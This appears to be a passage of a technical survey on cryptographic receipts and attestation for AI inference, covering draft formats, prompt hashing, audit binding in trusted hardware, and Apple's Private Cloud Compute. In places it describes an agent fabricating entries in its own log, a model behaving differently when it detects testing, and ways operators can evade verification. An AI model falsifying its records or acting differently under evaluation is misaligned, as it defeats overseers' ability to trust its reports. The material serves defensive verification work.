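Most published formats for such receipts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The ones discussed here are individual drafts, not adopted standards, and each expires after six months unless its author replaces it.

The proposed schemes have different purposes. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a receipt for one request to a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) defines a receipt that records whether a gateway passed a request to the model or blocked it. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) borrows from the signatures that mail servers use to show which domain sent a message. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) links an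 answer to signed records of the deployment, the weights and the training data so that its origins can be traced. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages the log of a whole agent session. AEX (Guan, preprint, March 2026) adds a signature to the responses of existing APIs.

| Design | Model | Policy | Request | Answer | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR v1 (Tsyrulnikov) | Name, version and hash | Version name | Hash | Hash | Draft, expires 6 January 2027 |
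| Attestation receipt (Chueayen) | Name | Names | Hash | No field | Draft, expires 9 February 2027 |
| Provenance seal (Flores) | Name | No field | Hash | Signed directly | Draft, expires 8 February 2027 |
| Inference signature (Sharif) | Name, version and hash | No field | Hash | Hash | Draft, expiry date of 2 October 2026 has passed |
| AIVS (Stone) | No field | No field | In the log but not hashed | In the log but not hashed | Draft, expires 8 March 2027 |
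| AEX (Guan) | Name, if the request includes it | Name of any policy for rewriting requests | Hash | Hash | Preprint |

None of the six has a separate field for the system prompt. If the hospital sends the prompt with each request, the request hash covers it. But in the worked example the supplier adds the prompt after the request arrives, so the request hash could stay the same even if the prompt's sentence about medicines changes. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version of AIR could hash the user's input, the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) already includes the system prompt in what it signs, along with the inputs, the model's attestation and the output.

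AIR records the policy as a label such as "policy-2026.02". An operator could rewrite the policy and keep the label, and Tsyrulnikov's own table of evidence lists nothing an outsider could use to check the policy. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) requires a `policy_digest` field, so the same edit would change the receipt.

A model name in a receipt may not identify a single version. Chueayen's example receipt uses "gpt-4o", an alias that OpenAI has pointed at several versions. Flores advises providers to name a fixed snapshot, because a seal with a broader name shows only that one of the models under that name answered.

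AIR's model hash is more precise. It can cover a single weight file, several files joined in order of their names, or a manifest that also lists the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) and configuration files. A receipt can state which method the software used, so anyone with the files can repeat the calculation. However, the hash identifies the files in storage. If the serving software compresses the weights as it loads them, the hash will still match, even though the running model can give different answers from the one the testers examined.

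Stone's format is the only one of the six built around a whole session. Each row of the log describes one action, and the row's hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the previous row's hash. The hash omits the action's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten them without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore replace a drug database's recorded answer in the log, and the verifier would still report an intact chain. Hashing the shortened text would have prevented this. Stone also makes the signature optional, and without one, anyone who edits a row can recalculate all the hashes after it.

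A supplier choosing a format should also check the licensing. Tsyrulnikov's *Statement about IPR* (2026), filed with the task force on 3 March, is a patent disclosure covering AIR and its later revisions.

### How AEX handles rewritten requests

AEX has the most detailed method for requests that change on their way to the model. The hospital's software chooses which fields of the request the attestation must cover and supplies a nonce. With ‖ for joining values, JCS for canonical JSON and the separators left out, the two main formulas are

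`request_commit = SHA-256( "AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(covered fields, rule for choosing them, nonce) )`

`output_commit = SHA-256( "AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ JCS(answer) )`

The labels at the start prevent anyone from passing off the hash of a request as the hash of an answer. The hospital can also list fields that must be absent, which would catch an intermediary that inserts one.

When the supplier adds the system prompt, the model receives a different request from the one the hospital sent. The supplier computes `effective_request_commit` by applying the first formula to the rewritten request, with the same nonce and rule. It then signs a record that links the old value to the new one. A hospital that knows the approved prompt can construct the rewritten request itself and calculate the expected value. The changed sentence about medicines would then produce a mismatch. If the hospital doesn't know the prompt,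 it learns only that a named party signed a record of the change.

Flores has a simpler check. The provider hashes the request it received, and the hospital compares that hash with the hash of the request it sent. If they differ, the verifier warns the hospital that someone modified the request but doesn't reject the answer, since adding a system prompt on the way is normal. The hospital gets no record of who made the change.

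Many assistants send an answer in small pieces as they write it, so AEX also has to protect against missing or rearranged pieces. It hashes each piece with its position *i*, then adds the result to a running value:

`H_i = SHA-256( "AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(piece i) )`

`chain_0 = SHA-256( "AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ request_commit ‖ effective_request_commit )`

`chain_i = SHA-256( chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i )`

When a letter is sent in 40 pieces, the provider signs chain_40. Suppose the last piece tells the patient to stop taking a blood thinner. If the connection fails before that piece arrives, the hospital never receives the final signature, so the verifier reports a truncated answer and the software can refuse to file the letter.

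Guan built a prototype and timed the checks on one computer. The median was about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 0.95 milliseconds for a request that two intermediaries had rewritten. The tests used a simulator in place of the model, so they are weak evidence of how a busy commercial service would perform, but they do show that the hashing and signing take little time.

### Prompts that are different for every user

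Suppose the supplier's template is "You draft discharge letters for {ward}. Today is {date}." As with Grok's template, no single approved hash matches the filled-in prompt in every session.

The manifest can instead contain the hash of the template, the values the software filled in, and the hash of the final text. The verifier fills in the approved template with the same values, hashes the result and compares it with the hash of the final text. If other code adds a paragraph afterwards, as happened to Grok in July 2025, the template's hash still matches but the final text's hash doesn't.

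The hospital also needs to check the values inserted into the template. If the ward name can be any text, someone could enter "Ward 7. List only the main medicines" and add an instruction to an approved template. The hospital should accept only ward names from a fixed list and dates in a fixed format. Free text, such as a doctor's note, belongs in the request, not the system prompt.

### Secret prompts

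A supplier that wants to keep its prompt from competitors can put a commitment in the manifest instead of a plain hash. This matters most for short or predictable prompts. If a competitor knows the whole prompt except which of 1,000 drug databases it mentions, they can use a plain hash to identify the database in at most 1,000 guesses.

Cryptographers call the secret random number in such a commitment a salt:

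`prompt_commitment = SHA-256( salt ‖ prompt )`

The supplier should keep the same salt for as long as the prompt stays the same and choose a new one with each new prompt. If it used a new salt for every session, the commitment would change every time and the hospital couldn't tell whether the prompt had changed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving that a provider ran a model correctly, uses a similar rule. When a hidden prompt changes, the provider makes a new commitment to the configuration with a fresh salt and reuses its commitment to the weights.

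The salt must also stay out of the receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests the session's nonce as one possible salt for hashes of requests and answers, but an AIR receipt that uses a nonce contains it in readable form, so anyone with the receipt could include it in each guess. AEX's nonce stops observers from recognising repeated requests by their hashes, but it likewise doesn't protect a short request from someone who can read the attestation. A person who has only the original text can't check a salted hash, so the supplier needs a safe way to give the salt to authorised verifiers.

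### Weights that the hospital cannot hash

If the hospital goes back to a closed model, the model's provider has to supply the hash of the weights, because neither the hospital nor its software supplier can compute it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method for auditing hosted models in which the provider publishes a hash commitment to a full-precision reference model at deployment. The provider also commits to the model's internal scores for each answer, so that an auditor can later demand a proof about the computation. For models too large to hash conveniently in one pass, Sharif proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results in a Merkle tree.

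The hospital's manifest can include the provider's signed commitment, but it should record where the value came from, because a hash the supplier computed from the files is different evidence from a hash the provider reported. If the provider's value changes, that is a good reason to repeat tests. An unchanged value is evidence that the model is the same only if the provider is honest. If the provider publishes no commitment, the manifest should give the dated snapshot name and label it as a name. Hashing the name would make the entry look stronger without adding information about the weights.

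### Retrieved documents and changes during a session

The assistant may look up the patient's test results or a treatment guideline after the session has begun. These documents can't be in the opening manifest, so their hashes belong in the receipt for the letter that used them. The software should hash each passage exactly as it gives it to the model, in order, and record the document's name and version. It should also keep a copy of each passage, because if the publisher later edits the guideline, the old hash will show that the text has changed but can't recover the original. Medical results often have few possible values (such as the eight common blood types), so their hashes also need salts.

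The supplier might also change the prompt during a session. The first manifest should then stay as it is, and the software should issue a new one that contains the hash of its predecessor. Each letter's receipt identifies the manifest in force and includes the hash of the previous receipt. A session with one change would produce this record:

| Event | Manifest in force | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
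| Session opens | A | The hospital's nonce |
| Letters 1 to 3 | A | The preceding record |
| Prompt changes | B | Manifest A and the receipt for letter 3 |
| Letters 4 and 5 | B | The preceding record |
| Session closes after 5 letters | B | The receipt for letter 5 |

The hospital can tell which letters the assistant wrote under the old prompt and review only letters 4 and 5. The closing record gives the number of letters, so the supplier can't leave out the last receipt without detection.

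Current drafts only partly support session receipts. Chueayen's draft has an optional field for the hash of an earlier receipt, but warns that this field can't expose an issuer that never records a decision. Each AIR v1 receipt covers one request. AIR v1 numbers the receipts within a session, but the numbering restarts when the software does, and software designed to deceive can assign any number. Tsyrulnikov's draft leaves links between receipts to a future version.

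The hospital also needs to know whether a missing receipt is suspicious. Under Flores's proposal, a provider can declare in a public register and in its internet domain's records that it signs every answer. An unsigned answer then counts as a failure. Gomes Marques's draft includes a way to document outages of the signing service, which would help an honest supplier explain missing receipts.

### Signing one prompt and running another

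The central weakness of all these designs is that the supplier's software could hash the approved prompt, give the model a different one, and sign the approved hash. The manifest would still have the right nonce and a valid signature, and every line of the hospital's report would be favourable. This could happen through fraud, or because a programmer hashes the prompt file and another part of the software adds text to the prompt later.

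The designers acknowledge that a valid receipt can be false or incomplete. Tsyrulnikov lists "workload honesty" among AIR's assumptions, meaning that the software must hash the data it actually processed. Flores writes that a provider can sign a false model name and the seal will still be valid. Stone warns that an agent in charge of its own log could invent actions from the start and still produce a consistent chain. According to Guan, AEX can't rule out a hidden prompt.

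Signed records are useful even when the signer might be dishonest. As Flores argues, a provider can deny an unsigned claim, but a false signed claim leaves the deceived customer with evidence. If a whistleblower later produces the prompt that the supplier actually used, the hospital can hash it and compare the result with the signed hash. Accidental mismatches are easier to prevent. The software should hash the text just before the model receives it, from the same memory that it passes to the model, so that the hash covers anything added earlier.

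Detecting deliberate substitution requires evidence that doesn't come only from the supplier's software. In a 2026 experiment with an emulated TPM, Sokolov tied an agent's record to a quote, which is the TPM's signed report of its measurements. A quote has a field for data provided by software, and Sokolov used it for the nonce and the hash of the recorded outcome. The supplier could put the hash of the session manifest in that field.

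Sokolov proposes giving reviewers two separate verdicts, one on whether someone had authorised the action and one on the machine. The pair "authorised" and "contested" would mean that the log looks proper but the machine's measurements differ from those expected. In an experiment with a made-up agent record, changing the model value produced this pair.

A quote doesn't remove the weakness by itself, because the chip signs whatever the software puts in the spare field. The quote helps if its measurements include the program that builds the prompt and someone has read that program and confirmed that it hashes the same text it runs. A program that hashes one prompt and runs another would then have a different measurement, which the hospital could reject. Other designs go further and use secure hardware to enforce the match between the record and what runs.

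AIR follows similar reasoning. When a receipt is meant as evidence that a model ran inside a TEE, Tsyrulnikov requires the hardware's attestation to cover the key that signed it. Otherwise, an attacker who stole the key could pair its signatures with an attestation from another machine. The attestation usually dates from when the software started, so the receipt shows that a key belonging to attested software signed the record, not that the hardware checked the machine when it wrote the letter. The attestation also leaves out the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation normally happens. Tsyrulnikov's company has implemented the full chain of checks for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, but not yet for Intel's equivalent.

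### Hidden steering of the model's words

A manifest can be honest about the weights and the prompt and still omit something that changes the answers. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, examines software that steers a model while it is writing. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a probability. Steering software can adjust these probabilities:

`new probability of word w ∝ P(w) × exp( λ × s(w) )`

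Here *P* is the model's own probability, *s* is a score for how much the operator wants the word, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant is about to recommend one of two clinics for a check-up and gives each a probability of 50%. The supplier has a commercial agreement with the first clinic and sets λ × s to 1.1 for that clinic's name and 0 for the other's. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the odds become three to one, and the first clinic appears in 75% of letters. The weights haven't changed and the prompt contains no instruction about clinics, so both hashes match.

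Camargo proves that answers alone can't reveal the cause. For any set of probabilities *Q* that uses only words the model could already produce, an operator can reach *Q* exactly by setting

`λ × s(w) = ln( Q(w) / P(w) )`

A different model could behave as *Q* without steering. The two services would give answers with identical probabilities, however many questions the hospital asked. If the hospital has a trusted copy of the original model, it can detect that the live service differs, but it can't tell whether steering, new weights or a hidden prompt caused the difference.

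Camargo therefore proposes a manifest with six hashes, covering the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval setup, any changes to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), any changes to word probabilities, and the sampling settings. The worked example has only the first two. Hashing the serving program might not cover the missing items, because a general-purpose program could read its steering rules from a separate file. A supplier that uses no steering should include an entry saying so, since a missing entry could also mean that nobody checked.

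Camargo's paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial reasons. Some adjustments of this kind are openly described and have ordinary purposes. Text watermarking, for example, changes word probabilities so that software can later recognise AI-written text. A steering entry in the manifest would not be evidence of misconduct, but the hospital should ask to see the rules behind it before approving the assistant.

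## Attestable Audits: carrying a test result through to a user's session

A session receipt can include the hash of a model card, but the scores in that card may come from a different model or be made up. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run the test and sign the score together with the model's hash. If the TEE later used to draft the hospital's letters has loaded weights with the same hash, the score applies to the model that wrote them.

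### Laminator's property cards

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues built an early version of this for small models in *LAMINATOR* (2024). Their term "ML property cards" covers model cards, datasheets describing training data, and a new type, the "inference card", which ties one output to the model and input that produced it. Hugging Face already let developers send a model to a trusted certifier to compute and sign a score, but this didn't help developers whose data was too sensitive to share. With Laminator, the developer runs the test on its own machine. A Python script calculates the property inside a TEE (Intel's SGX), and the hardware signs the result together with a hash of the script.

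| Claim | What the signature covers | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data, such as the share of women | Hash of the data, and the result | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | Hashes of the data, the model's architecture and the trained model | Up to 0.32% |
| Accuracy | Hashes of the model and test data, and the score | Up to 0.35% |
| A single answer | Hashes of the model, input and output | 40% to 3,955% |

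The researchers measured six models trained on census records, photographs of faces or film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters, about one five-hundredth the size of the language models discussed below. The percentages compare runs inside the TEE with and without the hashing and signing, so they exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

Single answers have such a high overhead because the hardware takes about 30 milliseconds to sign, while the smallest model answers in less than one. A faster method is to have the hardware attest once to a signing key that stays inside the TEE, and then sign each answer with that key. This reduced the added time for the smallest model from 29.67 to 0.88 milliseconds.

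The separate claims are more useful together. If an accuracy attestation and the inference card for an answer contain the same model hash, a customer knows how well the model that produced the answer did on the test.

### From the audit to the answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and to parties who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. When a TEE starts, it creates a key pair and publishes an attestation of the public key. Each party checks the attestation, encrypts its files and sends them to the TEE, so neither sees the other's files.

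1. *Prepare the model.* This stage is optional. The TEE compresses the developer's model M into a smaller version, Mq. It publishes an attestation containing both hashes.
2. *Run the audit.* A fresh TEE receives Mq and the auditor's code and data. It runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the audit code can interfere with the measurements, and produces one overall result, R. It publishes R and an attestation in a transparency log.
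3. *Serve users.* Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own, so a user can read them before sending a prompt. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash isn't the one in the attestations. If it matches, the TEE answers the prompt and signs the answer.

| Stage | What the attestation binds |
|---|---|
| Preparation | H(M), H(Mq) |
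| Audit | H(Mq), H(audit code and data), R |
| Each answer | H(M), prompt, response, R |

Each attestation also contains measurements of the software that the TEE loaded. If the developer serves the compressed model, the hash of Mq replaces the hash of M in the last row.

Suppose the log contains an audit result for the model with hash 9b41c7e0, the one in the hospital's session manifest. If someone at the supplier loads a newer model by mistake, its hash will be different and the TEE will shut down. The hospital will then get no letter, which is safer than getting one from an untested model.

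The paper's pseudocode has an error that an implementer would need to correct. The text describes the result, R, as part of the audit attestation, but in the pseudocode the hardware signs only the two hashes, and the TEE publishes R separately. A system built that way would prove that this model took this test, but not what it scored, so anyone who could alter R on its way to the log could change a score of 48% to 84%.

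The serving TEE doesn't compare R with a pass mark either. It will serve a model that scored badly in the audit as long as the hash matches, so the hospital has to read R and decide whether the result is good enough.

A developer that controls the machine might also cut the connection when a result looks poor and try again. The auditor would notice, because each run uses a new key and the auditor has to encrypt its files again. The hospital hears about abandoned runs only if the auditor reports them.

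### The prototype's speed and scores

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages that include attempts to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on a GPU, which ran the model at 16 bits per weight. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

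| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 500-token discharge letter would take four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. Based on the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times for the prototype, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core CPU.

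Almost all of the slowdown came from moving the model from the GPU to an ordinary CPU, which made it 99 times slower. Moving from there to the enclave made it only another 10% slower. The enclave doubled the cost mainly because it needed a larger machine, with some cores set aside for the host. The prototype showed that the protocol works, but its slowdown and cost are a poor guide to those of a TEE that includes a GPU.

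### Costs on confidential GPUs in 2026

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE from the processor to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. Schnabl and colleagues expected an implementation on these GPUs to have an overhead of perhaps five times. The overheads measured in 2026 are far lower.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on one H100 GPU. Confidential mode increased the average response time by 21% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. It reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% compared with normal mode. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the lower, confidential-mode figure.

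Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with carefully configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. They attribute the larger loss to the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In one test, each step of writing took about 185 instructions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Software that records the whole step and sends it as one instruction avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

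The two authors work for a company called Confidential.ai, and other operators may not match their tuning. A hospital's supplier would be wise to plan for a penalty closer to the H100 figures until it has measured its own system. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the penalty shrinks as batches and inputs get larger.

None of these figures includes the overhead of attesting an evaluation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured that overhead for *PAL*M*, a successor to Laminator for large generative models, on an H100 already in confidential mode. Running MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.73 minutes without attestation and 7.93 minutes with it, a difference of 12 seconds. The signed record covers the model, its tokenizer, the test data and the score, so it doesn't have the gap in Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode.

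The added time rose to about a minute when the test data stayed on disk instead of in protected memory. Whoever controls the machine could swap questions on the disk after the software had hashed the file, so the software has to hash each question as it reads it. The questions may also arrive in random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes together modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. Each hash also covers the question's position in the file, which exposes attempts to substitute one question for another.

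Attestation increased the time for a single answer from 15 to 43 seconds because the software spent 27 seconds hashing the model's files. Over a session of 50 prompts, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. A supplier could remove most of this added time from individual sessions by hashing the weights once at startup.

### Adding the system prompt

Attestable Audits binds the model, the prompt and the response, but it has no separate entry for the system prompt or the usage policy. For ToxicChat, the audit instructed the model to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user's message. The hospital's supplier would use the same weights with instructions to draft discharge letters. The model hash and R would be the same in both cases, although the audit never tested the second configuration.

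As with the request hashes in session receipts, the signed prompt may not cover instructions that the supplier's software adds inside the TEE.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, from September 2026, describes a design that signs the system prompt explicitly. It lets people ask questions about documents they aren't allowed to see. In one example, Alice has notes on a 54-year-old smoker with chest pain, and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms are consistent with stable angina. The TEE signs

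`H( system prompt, attested inputs, attested model, output ), nonce`

If the system prompt is secret, its owner publishes a commitment, and the verifier compares the signed hash with that commitment. A second model checks each answer for leaks of Alice's sensitive details, and a third rewrites any answer that fails. The TEE signs a record of what each model did, so an operator who removed the leak check couldn't produce the expected record.

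Hashing the main model took about a minute at startup. In the application that answers questions about a private document, hardware attestation then added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and a signing key inside the TEE reduced this to 0.005% or less.

This design doesn't sign an audit result or a policy document. A supplier could combine the two systems by signing the following values for each letter:

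`H(model), H(system prompt), H(policy), H(audit attestation), H(request), H(letter), nonce`

Even then, the audit score would apply to the hospital's configuration only if the auditor had used the hospital's system prompt. The audit attestation should therefore include the hash of the prompt used in the test, and the serving TEE should compare that hash with the hash of the prompt it is about to use.

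### Does an audit of a compressed model apply to the full one?

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model (Mq) and serve the full one (M), treating the audit as a valid approximation of an audit of M. The preparation attestation proves that Mq came from M, but not that the two behave alike.

Attestable Audits separately tested the effect of compression by running the same benchmarks on versions of the model with 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight. Counting only readable answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% on MMLU and the 8-bit version 57.5%. Their summaries were almost equally good. On 500 ToxicChat prompts, the 2-bit version gave 10 toxic answers, the 4-bit version 12 and the 8-bit version 11. These results support using a compressed model to approximate average scores on these tests. But two versions that each give 12 toxic answers could fail on different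 prompts, and a developer who knew the compression method might be able to train a model that behaves better when compressed than in its original form.

I think the hospital should insist on an audit of the exact files that the supplier serves. In 2025, memory limits made this difficult for large models, and Schnabl and colleagues noted that confidential mode didn't support several GPUs at once. Those limits have largely disappeared. Chantasantitam and colleagues evaluated Llama-3.1-8B without compressing it, and Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters across eight confidential GPUs. If the supplier compresses a model to save money, the auditor can test the compressed version and the TEE can serve that same version.

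### When a genuine score says little

Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct. In an extreme case, the audit code could ignore the model and print "100%", and the TEE would still sign the score and every hash would match. Under Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor agrees the code and data with a regulator. The hospital can't see the code or the data, so it depends on the regulator having read them carefully. Laminator also allows for certificates in which a trusted organisation vouches that a dataset suits a particular purpose. The hospital's software can check that the test data's hash matches the one in the certificate.

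The prototype's MMLU score of 51.4% rises to 57.4% if unreadable answers are left out. About one answer in ten was in the wrong format, so the score partly measures whether the model follows the instruction to reply with a single letter. The three CPU runs used the same compressed model and scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, a spread that the researchers attribute to random sampling. The toxicity rate of 2.4% is based on only 12 toxic answers, so the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%.

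A model may also have been trained on the questions in a public test, and keeping the questions secret helps with this. Attestation does not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

None of the three benchmarks involves writing a discharge letter. A more useful audit would run the assistant under the hospital's own system prompt, give it realistic patient notes, and count the letters that omit a medicine or change a dose. It would also need a large sample, because even if the assistant wrote 500 test letters without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

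## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking the server before sending a request

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. With a session receipt, the hospital learns what a server ran only after the patient's data has been sent there. With PCC, the user's device checks each server's attestation before sending a request, and a server that fails the check never gets data it can read.

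### One request from start to finish

Suppose one of the hospital's doctors taps "Summarize" on a long email. Apple's 2024 account of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes most of what happens next. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out further details in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by reverse-engineering the software on a Mac and an iPhone.

1. *Choose where to run it.* The phone's software decides whether its local model can do the job. Proofreading stays on the device, but email summaries go to PCC. The phone doesn't tell the doctor which happened, and no setting keeps everything local.
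2. *Get permission anonymously.* The phone has already proved to Apple that it may use PCC and received a long-lived token, which it exchanged for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the tokens "blind", without seeing their final form, so it can later recognise a valid token but not whose it is.
3. *Ask for servers.* The phone sends only the details needed to route the request. A load balancer replies with a small set of servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who the doctor is, so it can't steer this doctor's email to a server that someone has compromised.
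4. *Check them.* For each server, the phone verifies the hardware certificate and the attestation, then looks for the server's measurement (the hash of the software it loaded) in Apple's public transparency log.
5. *Encrypt.* The request contains the prompt, the name of the model and the settings. The phone encrypts it and makes the key available only to the servers that passed.
6. *Send.* A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token but can't read the email.
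7. *Answer and delete.* One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. It also discards its storage keys at every restart, so anything left on its disk becomes unreadable.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, reduce step 4 to a rule. If *m* is the server's measurement,

`accept = (the attestation of m is valid) AND (m is in the log)`

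The rule makes it hard for Apple to secretly give one user a special version of the software, because the phone would reject any release missing from the public log. But any release in the log passes, so the doctor's phone could use one release in the morning and a newer one in the evening, and both checks would succeed. A hospital that wanted to know about the change would have to save the measurements and compare them itself.

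### What the measurement covers

| Part | How PCC treats it |
|---|---|
| Operating system and start-up software | Measured, logged and published |
| Serving code | Measured, logged and published |
| Model files | Protected against alteration in the same way as the code |
| Runtime settings and assets sent to servers | Listed in Apple's security guide separately from the software layers |
| Prompt | Inside the encrypted request, so outside the measurement |
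| Usage policy | No entry |

In its 2024 account, Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code" but doesn't say whether each model's hash has its own entry. A request identifies the model by name, such as `instruct_server_v1.base`, which Dittmar and colleagues used. Their request also named an adapter, a small add-on that tunes a model for a task. An auditor would have to trace the model's name through the server's software to connect it to particular weights.

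Runtime settings are another gap. Apple's security guide, whose contents list ConductAtlas captured, describes settings and cloud-distributed assets that "manage node behavior during boot sessions", so two servers with the same measured code might behave differently. In some newer features, PCC servers also check other servers on the device's behalf, so the device relies on the first server's code to carry out those checks properly. The guide also lists a conversational agent that keeps limited information between requests, so the 2024 account of deletion after every response may no longer describe every feature exactly.

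For the features that Dittmar and colleagues studied, at least part of the system prompt seems to come from the device, since they changed it from their own Mac when testing whether the model favoured job applicants with certain names. An ordinary user doesn't see these instructions. If Apple puts instructions for a newer feature into the server software, the measurement would cover them, but the doctor would still learn only that the software was on Apple's list.

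Apple built PCC to protect privacy, so a hidden prompt is a minor problem for that purpose. Whether Apple can read the email depends on what the code does with it, and hardly at all on the wording of the summary instructions. The hospital's safety committee cares more about the wording. A new instruction to "list the main medicines" would not harm privacy, but it would be dangerous in a discharge letter because the letter could omit other medicines.

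### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promised to publish the compiled software of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Phones can therefore accept a release before researchers can read it. Apple also publishes source code for some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools and documentation for outside researchers and invited them to submit findings for a reward. The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac.

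Researchers can't compile Apple's source code into exactly the same files as Apple, so they can't use a hash to confirm that the published source matches the running software. Dittmar and colleagues found one place where the two seem to behave differently. The source contains a check of the signature on the long-lived token, but the servers still answered when the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, so the check was apparently switched off. The researchers could also use a "one-time" token several times. Neither finding opens PCC to everyone, because an outsider still needs a valid one-time token to send a request. In their conference slides, Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple clarified its documentation and left the checks as they were.

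The signature check is a useful warning for the hospital. The servers were presumably running an approved release, and the attestation was valid. The researchers found the discrepancy only by sending altered tokens and watching what happened.

The researchers also had to rely on the model's behaviour to check whether Apple had replaced it during testing. They sent more than 40,000 requests in total, and ran their main benchmarks between December 2025 and early March 2026. When they repeated some questions, they got the same results. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in Attestable Audits, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published figure when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers suggested that Apple might have used different settings, a different version of the test or a slightly different model. They couldn't tell which, because nothing tied Apple's published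 score to the release on its servers.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, for which Apple paid $150,000. The first program that runs when a server starts unpacked some downloaded archives without checking where their files would end up. Someone who controlled the server's configuration could use this to write files with full privileges and redirect operational data, including data about the model's work, to an outside machine. The configuration could also omit the hash that would have exposed a doctored archive. Sentry's researcher found all this in the Virtual Research Environment, which is good evidence that publishing the software helps, though the flaw is also evidence that a genuine, logged release can be insecure.

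### Approved software that keeps a copy

Husain and Nguyen ask whether approved software could secretly learn from the data it processes. Their example is Apple Reference Image, a service announced in September 2026 that certifies photographs as genuine. PCC develops the raw picture into a JPEG, so its software has to read the pixels.

The researchers built a small imitation of the service with two versions of the server program. One processed a photograph and kept nothing. The other returned the same processed photograph but also saved part of a gradient, the numbers that training uses to adjust a model. Both versions were in the imitation log, and with 27 photographs, both passed every check and returned identical files.

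The saved numbers were as good as a small copy of the picture. In the first layer of a simple network, the gradient for each weight is the pixel's value multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel:

`gradient for a pixel's weight = gradient for the bias × pixel`

The program saved both gradients, so anyone who had them could divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the pixel. If the weight gradient is 0.4 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the pixel is 0.8. The researchers recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of data.

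Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this, and their experiment didn't use Apple's servers. It also left out PCC's best defence against such a program. Apple would have to publish the version that saves gradients, where a researcher might find the extra code, and the data would still have to leave a server designed not to retain it. But the phone's check wouldn't detect the extra code. The protection depends on people reading the published software, and they may need to read settings and model files as well as code.

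### Google's data centres and Gemini technology

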